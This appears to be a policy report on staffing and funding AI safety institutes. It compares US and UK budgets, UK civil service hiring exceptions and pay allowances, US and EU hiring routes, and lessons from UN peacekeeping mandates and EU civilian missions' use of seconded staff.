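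A model costs about the same to test whatever the size of the government. For that reason, the think tank's calculation that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the UK does is best left out of a budget bid.

### What the US center and the UK institute have received

Much of the confusion about the US center's funding comes from mixing appropriations with *authorizations*, which only permit a legislature to provide money.

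| Period or date | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10m a year | Received |
| Fiscal 2025–26 | $10m in total | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Appropriation |
| Fiscal 2027 | $27m | President's request |
| June 2026 | $20m a year | Authorization in a bill that a House committee approved |
| Mid-2026 | $100m | Authorization in a discussion draft |

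The center's appropriation has not grown since fiscal 2024, FedScoop reported. In early 2025, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) urged Congress to grant NIST's request for another $47.7 million for AI. NIST's AI appropriation instead rose from $51 million in fiscal 2025 to $56 million in fiscal 2026. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ.

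The loan was meant for a narrower purpose than the center's present mandate, and it ran only to the end of fiscal 2026. The center may also have to repay much of it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that from February 2024 the fund required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and that from May 2025 it gave priority to full repayment. If the 2024 rule applies, the center owes at least $5 million.

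The president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, probably because it counts an inflation adjustment of almost $1 million for all of NIST's AI work. The center's increase was the only one requested for any NIST laboratory programme, in a budget that would cut the agency as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The House plan gave NIST's laboratories about the same total as the president requested, but that does not guarantee the center its share.

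Congress had not settled the budget by November. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a draft Commerce bill dated 12 November. The government was running on a stopgap law set to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). AP still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, enough for about 22 people at $454,000 per post.

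Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, one of the bills that would write the center into law, would authorize $20 million a year, although he told a hearing that the center will probably need close to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer cited a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Both explanations may be true. A later appropriations bill would still have to provide whatever money is authorized.

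The UK institute can plan further ahead. Its £240 million award from 2025 would last about three and a half years at the current £66 million a year. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 came in a package with £100 million for the separate biosecurity lab, as AFP reported. The new money would raise the institute's annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, but only to about £86 million if spread over six.

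The UK figures also allow a rough check of the American cost estimate. If the annual £66 million (about $88 million) pays for around 250 people, each costs about $350,000 in total, roughly a quarter less than the American estimate of $454,000. Founders outside the US should therefore redo the estimate with local pay and prices.

### What UN peacekeeping shows about unfunded mandates

The UN has struggled for decades to match peacekeeping resources to mandates. The Security Council writes each mission's mandate, the General Assembly approves the budget, and member states supply the money and the soldiers. In 1993 the secretary-general advised the Council that deterring attacks on the "safe areas" in Bosnia would take about 34,000 more troops. The Council chose a "light option" of about 7,600. Two years later Bosnian Serb forces overran one of the areas, Srebrenica, and killed around 8,000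 men and boys.

In 2000 a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, proposed that the UN Security Council leave a resolution for a large peacekeeping mission in draft until member states had firmly committed the troops and other critical support. The panel also wanted UN officials to tell the Council "what it needs to know, not what it wants to hear".

The Council did not regularly follow the rule. In July 2007 it authorized a joint mission with the African Union in Darfur of about 26,000 soldiers and police. The mission took over at the end of that year with only about 9,000, and it spent years asking for helicopters.

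In 2015 a second panel, led by the former president of East Timor, José Ramos-Horta, criticised "Christmas tree" mandates, to which the Council routinely attached standard tasks. It wanted the Council to begin with a political goal and a few priorities, then ask the secretary-general to return within about six months with a realistic plan for the next tasks. The idea won wide support but had less effect in practice. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres complained that the mission in South Sudan had 209 tasks.

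Some states pay their UN contributions late or not at all, and better mandates would not have solved that problem. In October 2025, UN officials said a cash shortage would force them to send home about a quarter of the peacekeepers in nine missions.

The AI Action Plan is somewhat overloaded with proposals, and nearly two fifths of its recommendations involve the Commerce Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. An institute could use both panels' ideas. A minister could publish the full mandate but set a start date for each task only when the finance ministry has confirmed the posts for it. The director could start with two or three priorities and return after six months with a costed plan for the rest.

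The comparison is limited because the UN depends on many governments to volunteer soldiers, while a single government can fund its own institute. This makes the Brahimi rule easier to apply in the UK, where ministers control both the tasks and most of the money. The US situation is more like the UN's, because the White House can assign work that Congress has not funded. EU civilian missions have a milder version of the problem when a two-year mandate depends on annual budgets.

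A small institute is also less dangerous than a small peacekeeping force, because it can test half as many models and still test them well. But its failures are harder to see, since outsiders may not notice that a test never took place. A firm commitment would have to cover access to models and a realistic hiring plan as well as money.

### Choices when the money falls short

The clearest choice is to drop tasks. The Institute for Progress costed a limited version of the US center, which shows where the cuts might fall. The center would keep core tests for weapons risks, cyberattacks, and backdoors and propaganda in foreign models. It would give up hackathons and joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and would do little to guide intelligence collection or help set up a national exchange for reports of AI-enabled attacks. The president's $27 million request would pay for roughly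 this version, but the administration has not removed the other tasks from the center's list.

Phasing suits tasks that depend on one another. An institute can build its cyber tests in the first year, run them in the second, and then offer to write standards based on what it learned. Ministers need to publish the order of tasks, or every department will assume its own comes first.

Contracting out work is quicker than hiring and makes sense for tests that don't require secret information. In December 2025 NIST put $20 million into two AI centers that the nonprofit MITRE would run, according to Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*. That was twice the US center's annual appropriation, so NIST could find money for AI when it chose to. But contractors need supervisors who can tell a good test from a bad one, and an institute that cuts its own experts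 to pay for contracts will lose that ability.

Another option is to charge other agencies for evaluations, which US law allows. This would suit a department that wants to know whether a particular model is safe to use, but paying agencies would get their tests first. A model that no agency will pay to test may have to wait, even if it carries the greatest risk. The Institute for Progress doubts that such sales could fund even the limited center.

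Moving money within the host agency is more promising. The think tank estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, though other laboratories would lose whatever the center gained. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, which would be better for buying secure computers than for paying salaries. A NIST foundation could raise private money if Congress created one, but some of it might come from the industry the center tests.

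A founder can spot a mismatch between budget and mandate before the institute misses a deadline. One sign is a task with no named person responsible. Another is permanent work that depends on temporary money, as happened with the US center's loan. A third is testing that regularly finishes after a model's release, although late access to the model can also cause this delay.

Performance targets can also reveal a mismatch. NIST gave Congress one measure for the center's proposed increase, the number of published reports on frontier models. NIST promised eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. The measure does not count standards, international work, advice to other agencies or unpublished tests, although the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that developers had not released. In June the administration stopped the center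 from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. While that continues, the center cannot meet either target, whatever its funding.

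## Hiring and paying technical staff

The sample clause on cyberattacks calls for 22 specialists, and few people with the right skills already work in government. AI companies want the same people and hire them quickly. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), these candidates expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission, which regulates recruitment to the UK civil service, had to decide how far the UK institute could depart from the normal rules to compete.

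### Why ordinary recruitment struggles

By law, the civil service must appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* set out the procedure. The department advertises the job with its pay and criteria. A civil servant chairs a panel of at least two people, which assesses every candidate against the criteria and ranks those who could do the job. The department must offer the job to the top candidate first, and it needs the Commission's permission to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary.

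The procedure works well when the panel understands the job. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the UK institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make niche technical talent harder to identify. Name-blind recruitment hides candidates' names to reduce bias, but a researcher's best evidence is often a paper or software with their name on it. Generalist panels may also reward a polished story about teamwork more than skill at breaking a model's safeguards. Wallich added that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff once they arrive.

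Much of this is habit rather than a requirement, because the Commission's principles leave the selection process to the department. They allow rolling recruitment and a 12-month reserve list of good candidates, and they do not require a standard interview. A founder can put engineers on every panel and set practical tests without asking for an exemption.

Pay is harder to fix. The first three rows below come from government job listings shown alongside the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024). The fourth describes a post at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

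| Employer and job | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| HM Land Registry, senior software developer | £46,058–£50,715 before any allowance | 2024 |
| Ministry of Defence, lead technical architect | £57,670 plus up to £15,300 | 2024 |
| Cabinet Office AI unit, lead engineer | £67,126–£103,924 | 2024 |
| Alan Turing Institute, two-year post | £45,505–£51,465 | June 2026 |
| UK institute, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | September 2026 |
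| US government, top of the GS-15 grade in Washington | $195,200 | 2025 |
| AI companies, packages that some UK institute staff gave up | "Multimillion-dollar" | May 2026 |

The New York Times described company pay packages as "multimillion" and put the UK institute's £145,000 pay limit at about $195,000. Even a $2 million package, the minimum that fits that description, would be about ten times the institute's limit. No government is likely to match that, and the UK institute has instead tried to pay enough that a good engineer can afford to take the job for other reasons.

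### How class approvals work

Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* allows the Civil Service Commission's rules to exempt some appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The rules list ten kinds of exception. An institute is most likely to use those for temporary appointments, highly specialist skills and secondments. Appointments under each of these three normally last up to two years.

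Departments can make most of these appointments themselves under "delegated authority" (Civil Service Commission, 2024). But they need the Commission's approval in advance for anyone whose pay reaches the minimum for Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the grade of a government director. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* puts that minimum at £97,000. The UK institute's third-highest technical level starts at £105,000, so under the ordinary rules it would have needed separate approval for every experienced engineer it hired by exception.

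In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for a faster way to appoint staff. Its parent department argued that the team had to start work urgently and that the skills could not be found across government. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let a department get approval for several appointments of a defined kind before it knows whom it will appoint. A bulk approval covers a list of named people.

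The Commission set conditions, which it calls guardrails, on the type of role and how the institute selected people. Candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and the department had to report each appointment. The pilot began with a few posts. The Commission raised the limit as the institute improved its reporting, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

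The results are partly public. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people at the institute, with notification dates between April and October 2025. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. Most were researchers or software engineers, but the list also includes a head of testing, a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer. A founder who asks for a similar approval should define the class broadly enough to include roles like these last three, since researchers depend on them.

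A class approval removes the wait for permission but does not shorten the selection process. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement listed six possible stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. These would be hard to fit into a week. The Commission gives no figures for the institute's hiring times, and it helped design the scheme whose success it describes. From the start, a new institute should record the number of days between application and offer so that it can tell whether the exemption is worth having.

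### When the two years end

An excepted appointment does not turn into a permanent job. Departments can make some temporary staff permanent, but only in junior grades. A researcher whose term is ending can leave, win a permanent post in an open competition, or stay longer if the Commission agrees to an extension. The department cannot simply start a new two-year term, because it needs the Commission's consent to appoint the same person under another exception within 12 months.

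People the institute appointed in April 2025 will reach the limit around April 2027. An engineer with a company offer will not wait until the last week to learn whether the job continues. A director who wants to keep someone should probably open the competition at least six months before the term ends, and tell recruits on their first day that the competition is how they can stay.

The founder also needs to check which organisation holds the approval, because a change of parent department could interrupt hiring. The Commission worked with the institute's former parent department, which the government later broke up. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned at the time that such a reorganisation takes a year and that "12 months is an eternity in AI". An interruption is less likely if the approval names the institute as well as its department.

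### Working out one salary

The UK institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a *technical talent allowance*. The base fits the civil service's pay grades, and the allowance brings the total closer to what the skills can earn elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains to applicants that the allowance is an ordinary part of their pay, with no restrictions on how they spend it. The posts sit outside the government's standard pay framework for digital jobs. These were the bands in September 2026:

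| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

An engineer in the middle of Level 5 earns £110,000, made up of a £61,620 base and a £48,380 allowance. The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base, or £17,851, towards a pension. If the pension covered the whole salary, the contribution would be £31,867. Paying part of the salary as an allowance therefore saves the institute about £14,000 a year and leaves the engineer with the same take-home pay but a smaller pension. Employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax of 15% on pay above £5,000, adds £15,750. The engineer costs about £143,600 a year in total, excluding office space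 and computing.

Applicants can easily misunderstand the offer. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer, AISI*, offered a pension contribution of £24,624 alongside a salary of £85,000. That is 28.97% of the full salary. At the same rate, the contribution on the job's base salary, then £42,495, would have been about £12,300. The larger figure may come from a standard template, but candidates considering a lower salary should be given the correct one.

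Total pay in the bands has also not kept up with prices or company salaries. Levels 3 to 6 ran from £65,000 to £135,000 in June 2024 and still did in September 2026. Base salaries rose over that period, which improved pensions, but allowances fell by the same amount. A founder who copies the UK system should agree with the finance ministry how the totals will rise each year, or the institute will have to argue again for its original pay advantage.

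### Routes in the US and the EU

The US center cannot copy the British scheme, but it has several other options under federal law. The quickest is usually *direct hire*, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans if the federal personnel agency accepts that candidates are scarce or the need is critical. The hiring agency must still announce the job publicly and pay on the normal scale. The top of that scale is almost the same as the UK institute's £145,000, but American AI companies generally pay more than British employers.

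The Institute for Progress argued that the center needs to pay senior researchers and team leads more than this, and suggested two routes. The first is the *excepted service*, which covers federal jobs outside the normal competitive system and includes some hiring authorities that allow higher pay. The second is senior scientific (ST) and senior-level (SL) posts, which are for top specialists who do not manage large organisations. These posts paid at most $225,700 in 2025 at agencies with an approved appraisal system, only about $30,000 above the ordinary limit. The difference might help keep a scientist who already wants to stay, but it will do little to attract one who is choosing between the center and a company.

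Senator Young's bill would extend NIST's separate authority to hire "critical technical experts." Until Congress extends that authority, the center would be unwise to rely on it to staff permanent teams.

Nationality also limits hiring in the US, where most competitive federal jobs are open only to citizens. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, although the April 2026 advertisement ruled out sponsorship for that hiring campaign.

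The European Commission has three main kinds of staff. Officials win permanent posts through EU-wide competitions, which often take a year or more. Temporary agents are paid on the same scale as officials but work under contracts. Contract agents are paid on a lower scale and usually go through an easier selection process. When the AI Office began recruiting in 2024, the Commission advertised for technology specialists as contract agents. It later sought a lead scientific adviser as a temporary agent at a senior grade. The Office could therefore offer one prominent scientist a good salary, but the engineers who would do most of the testing were offered much less than officials earn.

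| Route | Speed | Pay limit | Longest term | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: class approval | No separate approval for each person; up to six selection stages | £145,000 (2026) | Two years unless extended | Ends on a set date |
| UK: open competition | Slower; panel ranks all candidates | Same institute bands | None if permanent | Strong if permanent |
| US: direct hire | Faster; no ranking of applicants | $195,200 (2025) | None if permanent | Weak during probation, stronger afterwards |
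| US: excepted service | Varies; agency has more freedom | Varies; can exceed $195,200 | Varies | Usually weaker in the first two years |
| US: senior scientific (ST) or senior-level (SL) post | Slower if the agency has no free post | $225,700 (2025) | Usually none | Similar to other career posts |
| EU: official | Often a year or more | From about €6,000 a month for graduates (2025) | None | Very strong |
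| EU: temporary agent | Varies by post | Same scale as officials | Usually six years for a temporary post | Ends with the contract |
| EU: contract agent | Usually the fastest EU route | Lower scale | Usually six years for specialist posts | Ends with the contract |

No hiring route combines speed, high pay and job security. A new institute will probably need a quick temporary route to build the first team and a permanent one for the people who maintain its tests and remember why earlier tests failed. The UK rules make it awkward to move staff between the two, so the founder should plan that move before making the first appointment.

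### The people scientists depend on

If an institute hires only scientists, they soon have to do all its other work too. The AI Safety Institute's March 2026 advertisement for a deputy director put recruitment, human resources, finance, operations and security engineering under that post. The deputy director also has to obtain buildings, computing resources and approval for software. Engineers who are used to installing a program in five minutes might otherwise wait weeks for a government department to allow it.

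The institute's in-house recruiters are particularly valuable because they approach researchers and engineers who would not normally consider a government job. Security engineers matter just as much, because a developer has good reason to refuse to share an unreleased model with people who cannot protect it. Delivery managers keep several tests moving at once, and policy staff turn the results into advice that a minister can use. Without these staff, a researcher paid £130,000 may spend the week filling in procurement forms instead of testing a model.

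Founders can easily budget for too few support staff. The Institute for Progress estimated one support post for every six to ten technical staff, and thought this resembled the ratio at the UK's AI Security Institute. But *Director AISI*, the UK institute's job advertisement from June 2026, described a staff of about 200, over 100 of them technical. Up to half of the staff may therefore be non-technical. The gap between the two ratios is smaller than it appears, because the Institute for Progress counted policy staff as technical, while the UK total includes policy and national security teams. Even so, one support post for every ten other staff looks too low for an organisation that is growing and handles companies' secrets.

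Support staff can also be difficult to hire. The deputy director's salary range was £81,000 to £117,800, so the person running operations would earn less than many of the researchers they support. Applicants needed an active security clearance, which ruled out most people from technology companies. The institute's non-technical staff must also meet the civil service's nationality rules.

### Why people join and leave

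Staff at the UK institute told The New York Times that they saw the work as a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, an American who leads one of its red teams, studied at Harvard and then joined the institute instead of taking a job in San Francisco. The institute offers applicants early access to several companies' models, influence over government decisions, and freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. It also lets staff publish and gives them money for conferences. Companies can match some of this, but they usually cannot offer the chance to test their rivals' unreleased models.

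These explanations come from recruitment material and from people who accepted job offers, so they do not show how many candidates turned the institute down over pay. The best evidence that the approach works is that the institute assembled more than 100 technical staff in under three years, including former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

There is less evidence about departures, and it comes mostly from individuals. Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whose praise appears on the institute's careers page, have since left their posts there as chief scientist and research director. Wallich moved to an American nonprofit. Three departures are too few to show much about an organisation of this size, and some turnover is inevitable when many contracts last two years. An institute should publish how many people leave each year and how many posts are vacant, because a minister who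 sees only the total number of staff could miss the loss of an entire team.

Government-wide recruitment freezes can also leave posts empty. The number of people joining the UK civil service fell by over 30% in the year to March 2025, probably because of such freezes, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026). The UK's AI institute kept hiring. Another government might forget to exempt its new institute, which would then struggle to fill posts even with the budget and approvals in place.

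New US federal employees usually serve at least a year on probation, with few rights to appeal against dismissal. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing thousands of probationary staff across the government. Press reports suggested that the US center could lose many of its people, but they described plans, not a confirmed number of dismissals. If a young institute hires most of its team within a few months, nearly everyone is on probation at once, and a cut aimed at new employees in general can remove most of its expertise. After the 2025 dismissals, candidates may also want more assurance than a promise that the job is permanent.

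### Is special treatment fair?

Exceptions and allowances have drawbacks. People outside AI research may never hear about a job that the institute fills by exception, and managers under pressure to hire quickly may choose people they already know from the same few companies and universities. A researcher can also receive an allowance of £70,395 while an experienced official working alongside them receives none.

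The Civil Service Commission counted 4,498 exceptions in 2024–25, about 7% of all civil service appointments. Exceptions under class approvals have more safeguards than most, including set interviews, a time limit and regular reports to an outside regulator that can refuse to renew the arrangement.

The safeguards have gaps. The public list covers only appointments at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold, so it leaves out anyone hired by exception at the institute's two lower technical levels. It also omits salaries and any names the department has kept confidential. The Commission can hear complaints about open competitions but not about excepted appointments, so someone who would have been the best candidate for such a job has no obvious way to object.

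Departments do not always follow these rules. Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reported that an audit found departments making highly paid exceptional appointments, or extending others, without the required approval. Recorded breaches of all recruitment rules rose from 71 to 234 in a year, mainly because the auditors looked harder. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, the Commission judged that only about half of organisations had fully carried out its 2024 recommendations for managing exceptions. These findings do not single out the UK institute, but they show that time limits on appointments need to be enforced.

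The allowance is easier to defend than the hiring exception. When departments cannot raise pay within a grade, they often promote people instead. The Institute for Government found clear evidence of this "grade inflation", and the number of officials in the two grades just below the Senior Civil Service has risen by 132% since 2010. An open allowance for a scarce skill at least lets the institute pay a good engineer more without making them a manager. It is fair only if the institute ties it to the skill and reviews it when the skill becomes easier to find.

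The simplest improvement is to advertise posts publicly even when the law does not require it. The UK institute already advertises many of its technical jobs, so this need not make hiring too slow. It could also publish how many people it hires without open competition at each level, their pay bands, and how many later won a permanent post in open competition. If most did, that would be good evidence that the faster route had found the right people.

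## Using seconded staff: evidence from EU civilian missions

An institute that cannot hire enough specialists can borrow them from other employers, which looks quick and cheap. AI safety institutes are too young to have much of a record with borrowed staff, but the EU has relied on such staff for more than 20 years in its civilian missions. These missions train and advise police forces, border guards and courts in other countries under the Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP). Most of their international staff come on secondment from EU governments, and auditors and researchers have studied the results closely.

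### Who employs, pays and directs a secondee

A secondee has two bosses. The seconding body keeps the power to promote, while the host decides what the person does each day.

To staff an EU mission, the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes a "call for contributions" listing the open posts. Governments nominate candidates, and the EEAS selects among them. The lending state pays the salary and other costs of the secondment, while the mission adds a daily allowance, as DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, explains. The mission's managers direct and assess the work, but the lending state keeps formal command over its staff, handles disciplinary cases and can recall someone before the posting ends.

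Governments also control who can apply. In its *2-2026 Call for Contributions for the European Union Mission in Armenia* (2026), the EEAS reserved some posts for secondees and told applicants to ask their national authority to put them on its list. An excellent candidate may therefore never be interviewed if their ministry cannot spare them.

Other systems divide the costs and the control differently.

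| Arrangement | Whom the host can borrow | Who pays the salary | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK loan | A civil servant from another department | Departments agree; often the host | 12–24 months in the UK institute's 2024 advertisements |
| UK secondment | Someone from outside the civil service | Both sides agree | 12–24 months in the same advertisements |
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | An employee of a university, state or local government, or approved nonprofit | Both sides agree; the host often repays some or all of it | Up to two years, extendable to four |
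| US detail | A federal employee from another agency | The lender, unless the host reimburses it | Varies |
| EU seconded national expert | Usually a national official | The national employer | Up to four years at the Commission, exceptionally six |
| EU civilian mission secondee | An expert whom a government nominates | The lending state | One to five years in total, depending on the state and the danger |

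The terms of a secondment determine who pays for what. An EEAS notice for a security expert at its headquarters describes the post as "cost-free", meaning that the EU does not pay the expert's living allowances. In a "co-financed" post, such as one for a planner that the EEAS (2026) advertised, the employer still pays the salary but the EU pays the allowances. US law limits when agencies can lend each other staff for free. An agency generally cannot spend its appropriation on another agency's work unless that work also serves its own purposes, so the lender may have to charge for the person.

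Some tasks need only a short secondment. The EEAS (2025) asked governments for experts to join its mission in Ukraine for three months, with a possible three-month extension. An AI safety institute could borrow a virologist in the same way for one round of tests.

### What auditors found in Niger and Mali

The most detailed evidence comes from the European Court of Auditors' *Strengthening the capacity of the internal security forces in Niger and Mali* (2018). The EU set up a mission in Niger in 2012 and another in Mali in 2014 to train, advise and equip the police and other security forces. Their combined budgets up to 2017 were about €136 million, and staff accounted for 53% of each mission's spending. Governments seconded and paid more than half of the staff.

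The auditors read the missions' plans and reports, interviewed officials in Brussels and visited both countries in September 2017. They checked 46 of the 446 training courses in Niger and 16 of the 135 in Mali, along with 21 projects to buy equipment or renovate training rooms. They did not compare the two missions with others that had longer postings or more contracted staff, whom a mission hires and pays itself. The audit shows how staffing problems affected the work, but without that comparison it cannot separate the effect of secondment from the effect of working in a poor and dangerous region.

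| | Niger | Mali |
|---|---|---|
| Average occupancy rate | 72% | 77% |
| Posts filled through ordinary calls | 163 of 276 (59%) | 139 of 198 (70%) |
| Posts filled through extraordinary calls | 29 of 59 (49%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Ordinary-call posts with no applicants | 33 | 7 |
| Ordinary-call posts with one applicant | 71 | 26 |

In Niger, 104 of the 276 posts attracted one applicant or none, so the mission had little choice about whom it accepted. The mission had only 110 international posts in January 2017, so the figure of 276 must count many posts more than once, either because a secondee had gone home or because an earlier call had failed.

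Secondment does not explain every empty post. Contracted candidates could also apply for about half of the posts in Niger's ordinary calls and a third of those in Mali's. The auditors concluded that posts reserved for secondees were the hardest to fill, but gave no separate success rate for those posts. They attributed the shortage to the high level of expertise required, the need to work in French, the danger, and the low priority some governments gave the missions. When governments lowered the French requirement for some posts in 2016, more people applied.

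At the start of 2017 the Niger mission lacked 39 people, about 35% of its international staff. As a result, it launched fewer purchases than planned, evaluated none of its training and could not begin its work on arms and drug trafficking. The Mali mission had 50 vacancies, largely because it had just gained 30 new posts, but it coped somewhat better by sharing the work among its existing staff.

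Turnover also caused delays. Secondments lasted about two years on average, and only one year for some governments, so staff had little time to learn the EU's procedures and the local conditions. In five cases in Niger, the staff who had decided what equipment to buy or written the specifications had left by the time it arrived. Their successors had not designed the purchases and had no training in managing them. In six other projects, the equipment arrived long after the courses the mission had ordered it for.

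Short funding periods made this worse. Each mission had a two-year mandate but an annual budget, and from 2017 it had to hand equipment over to its users within the budget year. In landlocked countries with few suppliers and long delivery times, this deadline left a new official little time to learn the job.

Good records seem to have limited the damage from staffing problems. The Mali mission's staff entered trainees in a database, checked which courses they had already taken and wrote a report on each course. The Niger mission could not produce proof of attendance and evaluation forms for half of the courses the auditors checked. Both missions depended on short secondments and had many vacancies, so the staffing system alone cannot explain the difference.

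The Niger mission also started badly. It took 18 months to become a legal entity, and until then its head signed every contract in his own name and was personally liable. For the first six months its staff lived and worked in hotels, with no offices, computers or mobile phones. The EEAS learned from this and gave the Mali mission legal status and a set-up budget before operations began. If an AI safety institute borrows a cyber specialist for 12 months and spends the first three arranging a clearance and a secure laptop, it loses a quarter of the secondment.

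The missions' own reports would not have shown how well they were doing. Most of the Niger mission's performance indicators were only lists of activities. The Mali mission's indicators were outputs, such as meetings, with no target number. Neither mission checked afterwards whether people used their training or equipment. Auditors visited a crisis centre that the Niger mission had equipped in Agadez, in northern Niger, and found problems that a count of items delivered would have missed. The centre had no chairs, its printer had no toner, its radio equipment did not work and two vehicles had hardly moved.

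Neither mission was supposed to be permanent, but the EU had no detailed plan for ending either. Local officials and other donors generally praised the missions' work and expected both to be needed for years. The auditors agreed that the missions had strengthened the security forces, but slowly and without making the results last.

The European Court of Auditors recommended longer secondments, wider use of contracted staff, and reserve lists of candidates who could fill vacancies quickly. The EEAS accepted this advice in 2018, but in 2025 it decided that the missions had too many contracted staff.

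### The EU's return to secondment

In November 2018, EU governments agreed the Civilian CSDP Compact, a set of 22 political commitments, including one to raise the seconded share of the missions' international staff to at least 70%. DGAP found that this share had fallen from 83% in 2010 to 65% in 2019. A year after the agreement, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that the decline had not yet reversed. A new Compact in 2023 extended the 70% target to every type of post, including support jobs, and aimed to have secondees in all management, operational and other key posts by summer 2027.

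The EEAS's *Increasing the presence of secondment experts in civilian CSDP* (2025) set out how to increase the use of secondees. At the end of 2024 the missions had 1,276 international staff, of whom 435 were on contracts. About 66% were therefore secondees, almost the same share as in 2019. The number of contracted staff grew from 370 in 2018 to 481 in 2023, and fell in 2024 only because the Niger mission closed.

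The EEAS gives several reasons for preferring secondees. They bring recent experience from their own police forces and courts, and serving officers often work more easily with their counterparts abroad. Governments also take more interest in a mission when they send their own people. Long-serving contracted staff may grow too close to local officials or become exhausted from working in dangerous places, and some had worked in the missions for more than eight or ten years. They also fill posts where secondees could gain experience, so governments have less reason to train people for those jobs.

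The argument about recent experience is strong for fields that change quickly. The worry about local ties is plausible, since diplomats usually move every three or four years for the same reason, but the EEAS cites no case in which a contracted employee's judgement suffered. Governments do lose the chance to train people when a contracted employee stays for ten years, but they had often failed to offer anyone for the post.

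The policy limits contracted staff to six years in one mission. For high-risk missions, the limit applies to total time across all of them, and anyone who reaches it must wait a year before joining another. A two-year transition protects people who would otherwise have to leave at once. The EEAS also reserves vacant posts for secondees, and reopens them to contracted candidates if two calls for contributions fail. It makes exceptions, particularly for security and for communication and information systems, where a gap could put the whole mission at risk. These exceptions are relevant to AI safety institutes because a large part of an institute's work depends on similar jobs.

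### Who saves the money and who controls supply

According to the EEAS, filling a post with a secondee instead of a contracted employee saves €49,000 to €62,000 a year. The missions would have needed 53 more secondees to reach 70% at the end of 2024. If these had replaced contracted staff, the EU's foreign policy budget would have saved €2.6 million to €3.3 million a year.

Most of this saving is a transfer, because the lending state pays the salary instead. The EEAS does not estimate that cost or the cost of leaving a post empty until someone volunteers. The same happens within a single government. Suppose the UK's National Cyber Security Centre lends the UK institute an engineer who would otherwise cost the institute about £143,600 a year. The institute saves the full sum, but the government still pays the engineer's salary through the centre, which must do without the engineer or hire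 someone else.

A secondee who is free to the host is often expensive for the employer that lends them. DGAP, which interviewed officials in 12 EU countries, found that foreign ministries promised secondees whom interior and justice ministries then had to supply. Those ministries have police forces and courts to run at home, and they often received no replacement for the person they lent. A SIPRI paper from January 2026 noted that a secondment can also hold back the secondee's career at home.

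A few governments also supply most of the secondees. In June 2019 eight governments provided 69% of them, and at the time of the 2018 audit France provided 53% of the international staff in Niger. A mission like that depends heavily on one government's decisions. Some countries, including Germany, Finland and the Netherlands, reduce the problem by recruiting people from outside the civil service specifically for secondment. This widens the pool without taking anyone away from a police force, but it is close to the government hiring contracted staff itself.

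### Adoption and early results

The 2025 policy seems to have taken effect, though the public evidence is indirect. The Austrian Parliament's *Note on the Implementation of the Policy Paper* (2025) records an implementation note for meetings of the governments' civilian crisis committee on 30 June and 2 July 2025. Based on an interview with one official, SIPRI (2026) reported in February that headquarters had recently told the missions to limit how long contracted staff could stay.

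The results are even less clear. The EEAS welcomed a rise in the seconded share at a conference in April 2026 but gave no figure (*Strengthening Recruitment and Cyber Resilience*, 2026). It also reported "record recruitment", meaning 73 calls for contributions in 2025, up from 67 in 2024. A call is a request for staff, so the increase could just as easily mean that more posts were empty. The missions still had more than 70 vacancies to fill in 2026.

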